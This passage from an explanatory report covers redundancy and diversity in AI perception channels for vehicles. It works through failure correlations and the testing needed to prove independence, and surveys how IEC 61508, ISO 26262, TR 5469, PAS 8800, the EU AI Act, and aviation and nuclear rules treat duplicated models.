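With the hard inputs, the guarantee does not hold for 523 demands in a million, while a single module would miss 1,000. Four times the computing power therefore improves the guarantee less than twofold. If the vehicle stops whenever no three modules agree, it wrongly drives on for only 37 demands in a million. If any one of the four modules could apply the brakes alone, this would happen only once in a million demands, and the vehicle would not need the protocol.

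In one of the paper's examples, four of a car's five modules classify an object as a plastic bag, while the fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake. The majority outvotes it, and the car drives on. deVadoss and Artzt assume that the fifth module is wrong, but if it is the only one with a sensor that can recognise the person, the same vote causes an accident. They also discuss letting a single alarm trigger the brakes, and the false stops this would cause.

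The protocol is better suited to modules that an attacker has taken over or that send contradictory messages. For errors that all the networks share, deVadoss and Artzt suggest adding a completely different system, such as a simpler rule-based one. They compare it to the Space Shuttle's fifth computer, whose software was written independently of the program on the other four. When the modules vote, though, a rule-based system has just one vote among several, whereas in the Simplex architecture it can overrule the model.

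### Making a miss less severe

All the measures so far make misses rarer. The designer can also limit the vehicle's speed, the force of its motor or the weight of its load. The energy of a moving vehicle grows with the square of its speed, so a vehicle at half speed hits a person with a quarter of the energy. Suppose that at the lower speed only one miss in ten causes a serious injury. With the detector unchanged, serious injuries fall to

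100 × 0.0011 × 0.1 = 0.011 a year.

The vehicle still hits someone about every nine years, but most of these people have only minor injuries. Lowering the speed also reduces the risk from learned errors that nobody has discovered, because it does not require anyone to know which people the model misses or why. It probably prevents some collisions too, because the vehicle needs less distance to stop and people have more time to get out of the way.

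A slower vehicle gets less work done. If the owner bought a second slow vehicle to make up for this, and each met as many people as the original did, the two would cause 0.022 serious injuries a year and exceed the limit. The designer also needs separate evidence for the one-in-ten figure. A slow vehicle with a strong motor can still crush someone against a rack, so the designer may have to limit the force as well.

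| Arrangement | Misses a year | Serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| Camera channel alone | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Identical second channel | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| No driving in the picking aisles | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Lower speed | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Laser scanner that misses 5% of the camera's misses | 0.0055 | 0.0055 |
| Laser scanner and lower speed | 0.0055 | 0.00055 |

The last row multiplies the two reductions, which is correct only if the people both channels miss are no more likely than others to suffer serious injury. They may well be more likely to. For example, the camera's model might not recognise someone who has collapsed on the floor, the scanner's beam might pass above them, and a loaded vehicle would injure them badly even at walking pace.

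## How can independence be shown, and what do standards and laws require?

With a laser scanner that misses 5% of the people the camera misses, the warehouse vehicle would stay well within its owner's limit of 0.02 serious injuries a year. But the 5% was only an assumption, and an assessor will want evidence for it. Getting that evidence takes a lot of testing, because showing that two channels rarely fail together requires about as many tests as showing that the pair as a whole rarely fails. That is probably why standards mostly call for engineers to analyse possible shared causes rather than measure a correlation.

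### How many tests a rare failure takes

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure, so the warehouse vehicle needs 15,000 test demands without a miss.

Gottschalk and colleagues applied the rule to driverless cars. In German traffic in 2019, people drove at least 250 million km for each death that a driver caused. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that the public would expect a driverless car to be at least ten times safer, and that errors of perception may use up half of the permitted risk. That allows one fatal perception error in

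250 million km × 10 × 2 = 5 billion km,

and showing it takes 15 billion km without such an error. Neighbouring camera images are almost the same, so they count only one image, or frame, every 10 m. This gives 1.5 trillion frames, and somebody has to mark in each one what the model should have detected. At five minutes a frame and the German minimum wage, the labels would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of what Germany's economy produced that year. This is their most favourable case. With stricter assumptions they arrive at 23,000 trillion frames.

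Suppose the car has two channels and needs only one of them to detect a danger. If they fail independently, each can be allowed to fail once in about 71,000 km, the square root of 5 billion. The developer tests each channel separately, and either channel could pass by luck, so Gottschalk and colleagues raise the confidence for each test from 95% to 97.5%, which replaces the 3 in the rule with 3.7. Each channel then needs about 260,000 km of testing, and the two together need 52 million frames, nearly 29,000 times fewer than before.

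A failure correlation of 0.01 removes most of this saving. When one channel fails, the other then also fails about one time in a hundred, so each channel may fail at most once in 50 million km. The saving is a factor of 100, which leaves 15 billion frames. Testing the channels separately and at higher confidence raises this to 37 billion.

The same calculation works for other correlations and for the warehouse vehicle. All the figures assume that no channel fails during its test.

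| What the developer tests | Vehicle: demands | Car: frames |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system | 15,000 | 1.5 trillion |
| Two channels separately, correlation 0 | 520 | 52 million |
| Two channels separately, correlation 0.01 | 740 | 37 billion |
| Two channels separately, correlation 0.25 | 9,200 | 920 billion |
| Two channels separately, correlation 0.6 | 22,000 | 2.2 trillion |

At a correlation of 0.6, close to what Gottschalk and colleagues measured between separately trained networks, testing the channels separately takes more data than testing the whole system. A correlation of 0.01 is acceptable for the warehouse vehicle because its owner's limit is lenient. Each of its channels could miss 1.4% of people if they failed independently, so a correlation of 0.01 adds little. The car's channels may fail only once in 71,000 km, and a correlation of 0.01 is very large compared with that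 rate.

### Proving that the correlation is low

A developer who wants to use one of the less demanding rows must show that the correlation is that low. Gottschalk and colleagues worked out what showing this requires in the best case, where the true correlation is zero. The saving is nearly complete only if the correlation is no larger than one channel's failure probability, which is √p when p is the permitted failure probability of the whole system.

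In N joint tests of two channels, the measured correlation scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. If it comes out at exactly zero, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the true value is below 1.645/√N. So

1.645/√N ≤ √p, which gives N ≥ 2.7/p

Testing the whole system directly takes 3/p, so proving the low correlation instead saves the developer little testing. For the car, it takes 13.5 billion km rather than 15 billion.

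The formula is only approximate for such rare failures, but the reason for the result is simple. When both channels fail on the same demand, the whole system fails, so anyone who wants to measure how often this happens has to wait for the system to fail.

Looking only at the first channel's failures saves little testing. The warehouse vehicle meets its limit if the scanner misses no more than 18% of the people whom the camera channel misses. Fifteen camera misses would be enough to show this if the scanner detected the person every time. But the camera channel misses only 11 people in 10,000, so collecting fifteen misses takes about 13,600 demands, nearly as many as testing the two channels together. The owner's limit doesn't require full independence, which would take about 2,700 camera misses and 2.5 million demands to show, or 25,000 years of work for one vehicle.

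Testers can save time by deliberately creating situations in which the camera misses people. If they know that the model fails to recognise crouching people, they can ask fifteen volunteers to crouch in front of the vehicle and check whether the scanner detects them all. This takes an afternoon and is probably the best use of a small test budget, but it covers only known triggers. If the model also misses people in reflective jackets, the test with crouching volunteers doesn't show whether the scanner would detect those people.

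### Mobileye's case for separate sensors

Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and driverless systems, argues that using separate sensors does justify the shorter tests. Its 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, sets a target of at most one accident caused by the car's own mistakes per billion hours of driving. Checking the sensing directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, the amount 3.3 million cars do in a year.

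The paper proposes three subsystems that use different technologies, with a majority deciding whether a situation is dangerous. It distinguishes two mistakes. In a "miss", a subsystem treats a dangerous situation as harmless. In a "ghost", it reports a danger that does not exist, and the car may then brake hard in front of another one. The paper does not assume that the subsystems are fully independent. It assumes that two of them make the same kind of mistake at once with a probability of at most

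c × p₁ × p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are their separate probabilities and c is a constant. With three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake, the majority is wrong with a probability of at most

6cp²

when no subsystem makes either mistake with a probability above p. If p is one in 100,000 and c is 1, this comes to 0.6 in a billion. Developers would therefore need on the order of 100,000 test examples for each subsystem instead of a billion.

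The result depends entirely on c. If p is one in 100,000, c can be at most 1.7 to meet the target. Since c is roughly 1 + ρ/p, a failure correlation of 0.01 would make c about 1,000 and the bound about 600 times the target.

The paper supports a low value of c by explaining how the sensors work. Radar works in bad weather but can give false readings from irrelevant metal objects, whereas a camera works less well in bad weather and hardly reacts to metal. Fog, heavy rain and snow disturb both cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. But the camera would tend to miss objects, while the lidar would tend to detect objects that aren't there when its light bounces off particles in the air. Because these errors differ, they don't produce a wrong majority. The affected sensors would also make the car drive slowly in thick fog, so a needless emergency stop would be less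 dangerous.

These are good reasons to expect a much lower correlation than between two models that share a camera, but they are not a measurement of c, and 1.7 is a very strict limit. If two subsystems made all their misses in the same difficult 1% of driving hours, such as those with heavy snow, and failed independently within those hours, c would be 100 and the bound would be 60 times the target. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their measurements on small networks do not directly apply to sensors as different as camera, lidar and radar. So neither side has shown what the correlation is.

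Mobileye's later design has two channels, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, each channel has to detect everything around the car, and the company has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. Mobileye says its design requires tens of thousands of hours of data for validation, while the common approach of merging the data from all sensors first would require hundreds of millions of hours for every software update. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* gives the figure for the common approach as "millions" of hours, so the size of the reduction is evidently a rough estimate.

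*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calculates failure rates for such a design. If each channel fails on average once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times better than the paper's target of 10 million. But if one in 100 of each channel's failures also affected the other, the pair would fail once in a million hours, ten times more often than the target allows. To meet the target, the channels may share at most one failure in 1,000. Showing that would take about 3,000 failures of one channel with none shared by the other, and collecting them would take 30 million hours. Testing the whole system against the target would take the same time.

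Mobileye says it can check its detection of vehicles and pedestrians offline with data collected over billions of miles from customers' driver assistance systems. These data are excellent for testing the camera channel, but they can show joint failures only if the same cars also carry radar and lidar. According to the 2017 paper, few cars had lidar at the time.

Some of the design's advantages don't require the two channels to be exactly independent. If one channel breaks down, the car can continue on the other, as Mobileye's head Amnon Shashua points out. Two complete channels with different sensors should also be safer than one of them alone, even if the gain is a hundredfold instead of ten-thousandfold. The argument is weakest when used to calculate a precise reduction in testing, because the correlation between the channels is unknown.

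*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on how to reduce the testing of automated cars, accepts that separate targets for each channel can save effort, provided the developer analyses whether the channels are independent or uses a statistical model that includes their dependence. One such model, the beta-binomial, lets the failure probability vary from one situation to another, as difficulty does in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The developer still needs data to determine how much it varies.

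*AVD* (2026), a paper on a remotely controlled wheelchair, makes a modest claim about independence. Covering the lidar's opening degraded its readings but did not affect the motion sensor, while vibration affected the motion sensor and hardly disturbed the lidar. On one recorded occasion, the channels did not drop out together. The paper concludes that this shows one separate failure but does not establish independence, because both channels share a power supply and a main computer.

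### How functional safety standards treat the two kinds of fault

Companies rarely have to prove a correlation, because the main standards don't require it. In IEC 61508, the failure probabilities and rates of the four safety integrity levels apply to random hardware faults. For systematic faults, the standard instead prescribes how developers should work, for example how to write the specification, review the design and test the software.

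A second computer with the same model therefore improves the calculated figure for hardware but does not replace any of the work on the model. Under IEC 61508, two components whose developers each guarded against systematic faults to a certain level can together count as one level better, but only if engineers justify that the two are sufficiently independent. Two copies of a model share the same training, so an assessor has no reason to rate the pair higher than a single copy.

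ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, uses IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure. A learned error fits this definition because correcting it takes a design change, such as retraining, rather than a new computer. ISO/IEC add that data shape AI's behaviour more than specifications do, so developers need extra measures against systematic failures.

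ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, deals with redundancy through a rule called decomposition. Suppose the requirement that a car brake for pedestrians has the highest integrity level, ASIL D. The developer may split this requirement between two channels and develop each to the less demanding ASIL B, provided the channels are sufficiently independent and each can meet the requirement alone.

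To show independence, engineers analyse dependent failures. They look for common causes, such as a shared power supply, a shared sensor or a mistake in a shared requirement, and for failures in one channel that spread to the other. They must argue that each one they find cannot make both channels fail, or change the design until it cannot. The result is an argument about causes, without a measured correlation between the channels' failures.

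Under the standard, duplicating a device or its software is generally not enough to lower the integrity level, because a systematic fault affects both copies. An exception is possible if the analysis shows that the shared cause leads to a safe state. The warehouse vehicle's model does not qualify, because the vehicle keeps driving when both copies miss a person.

An analysis of causes can miss gaps that two sets of training data share. Engineers can trace a power cable on a drawing, but the drawing won't show that two suppliers' training images both lack crouching people. For trained models, the analysis would have to cover where the images came from, who labelled them and by what rules, and which earlier models the developers started from.

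### Guidance written for AI

TR 5469 partly addresses this by recommending that designers combine redundancy with diversity to make systematic failures less likely. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical Indian edition of the report. It lists several sources of diversity, including different teams, labelling rules, training data, problem formulations, sensors, hardware and kinds of AI. Separate labelling rules are useful, but designers could easily overlook them. If one channel's labellers mark a person only when they can see a face, the other channel's labellers should follow a different rule.

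The same chapter is too optimistic about separately trained models. It describes them as "unlikely to produce erroneous results for the same test cases", but the experiments with separately trained networks found failure correlations of 0.5 and more. The report also gives no threshold for how different two models have to be. It mentions that there are many measures of diversity but leaves open whether they are suitable for choosing models.

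Where a safety case relies on redundancy, the report suggests using simulation to show that the redundant networks have no common cause failures. Simulated frames are much cheaper than frames labelled by hand, because the simulator records where it places each person, and this makes very large tests more practical. But if the simulator's programmers left out crouching people, both networks will do well in it even if neither can detect them. Simulation can reveal common failures, but it can rule them out only for the situations it includes.

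The report also advises testers to include rare but harmful events more often than they occur in reality, so that their frequency in the test reflects their risk. Using the crouching volunteers to test the warehouse vehicle would do much the same. The report cites research showing that deep neural networks are not very vulnerable to soft errors, such as a value in memory altered by radiation. Some of the faults that a duplicate computer protects against are therefore ones the network would often tolerate anyway, although the duplicate still helps when a whole computer breaks down.

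TR 5469 gives guidance for all industries and contains no requirements. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as PAS 8800, adapts some of TR 5469's ideas to cars, including its patterns for redundant designs. PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 to cover AI that malfunctions, and ISO 21448 to cover AI that works as designed but cannot handle a situation, such as the vehicle that misses a crouching person.

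PAS 8800 has a clause on conformity, so a company can claim to follow it, but ISO describes the document's purpose as guidance. ISO considers it impossible to specify in detail what makes the remaining risk of an AI system acceptably low, because uses differ widely and the technology changes quickly. Each project has to build its own argument that its AI is safe. The examples of architectural measures are in a clause of examples and an annex marked "informative", so the annex sets no requirements.

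A working group with experts on both AI and functional safety is writing a successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will have three parts.

- Part 1 contains requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for it, developers are to use it together with the existing functional safety standards. DIN lists it as a project that began in February 2025.
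- Part 2 contains guidance on methods and designs, as ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* explains. It also covers conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment controlled by AI, such as a simple checker that can overrule a model.
- Part 3 contains examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change considerably before publication.

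Part 1 matters most for redundancy, since it could turn the list of ways to diversify into something an assessor can check.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. It requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans.

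The article requires resilience and permits redundancy as one way to achieve it. It does not distinguish between copies and diverse channels. A developer could therefore present a duplicated model as a redundancy solution, but the duplicate would not make the model more resilient to errors it has learned, which the article also covers.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed them. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Cars, aircraft and trains have their own approval laws, and Article 15 does not apply to them directly.

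Aviation law is much stricter about shared causes. The US rule for large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1309, requires that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable and that no single failure cause one, however unlikely that single failure is. The European rule is similar, and in its guidance the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats several failures as a single failure unless they can be shown to be independent. Under this principle, two copies of a model count as one channel until the manufacturer shows that they fail independently, even if the calculated probability of failure is low.

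Since 1993, the policy of the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been that applicants must examine whether people would still be safe if one software fault disabled all the channels of a digital protection system at once. If not, applicants must add a different means of protection that the same fault is unlikely to affect. This approach avoids the problem of proving a low correlation between channel failures, because it assumes a correlation of 1. Since 2023, applicants may also use risk calculations to justify other solutions.

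ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a contract, a regulator or a law makes them binding. Carmakers, for example, commonly require their suppliers to follow ISO 26262.

| Text | Status in October 2026 | Can a second copy of a model count as independent? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it | Only if engineers justify it |
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it | Generally not, for systematic faults |
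| TR 5469 | Advice | Recommends diversity, sets no threshold |
| PAS 8800 | Voluntary, mainly guidance | Each project has to argue its own case |
| TS 22440 | In preparation | Not settled |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with duties from December 2027 | Does not address it |
| 14 CFR 25.1309 and EASA's guidance | The US rule is law, the guidance explains its European counterpart | Not until the manufacturer shows it |
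| US nuclear policy | Applied when plants seek a licence | No, applicants assume that all copies fail together |
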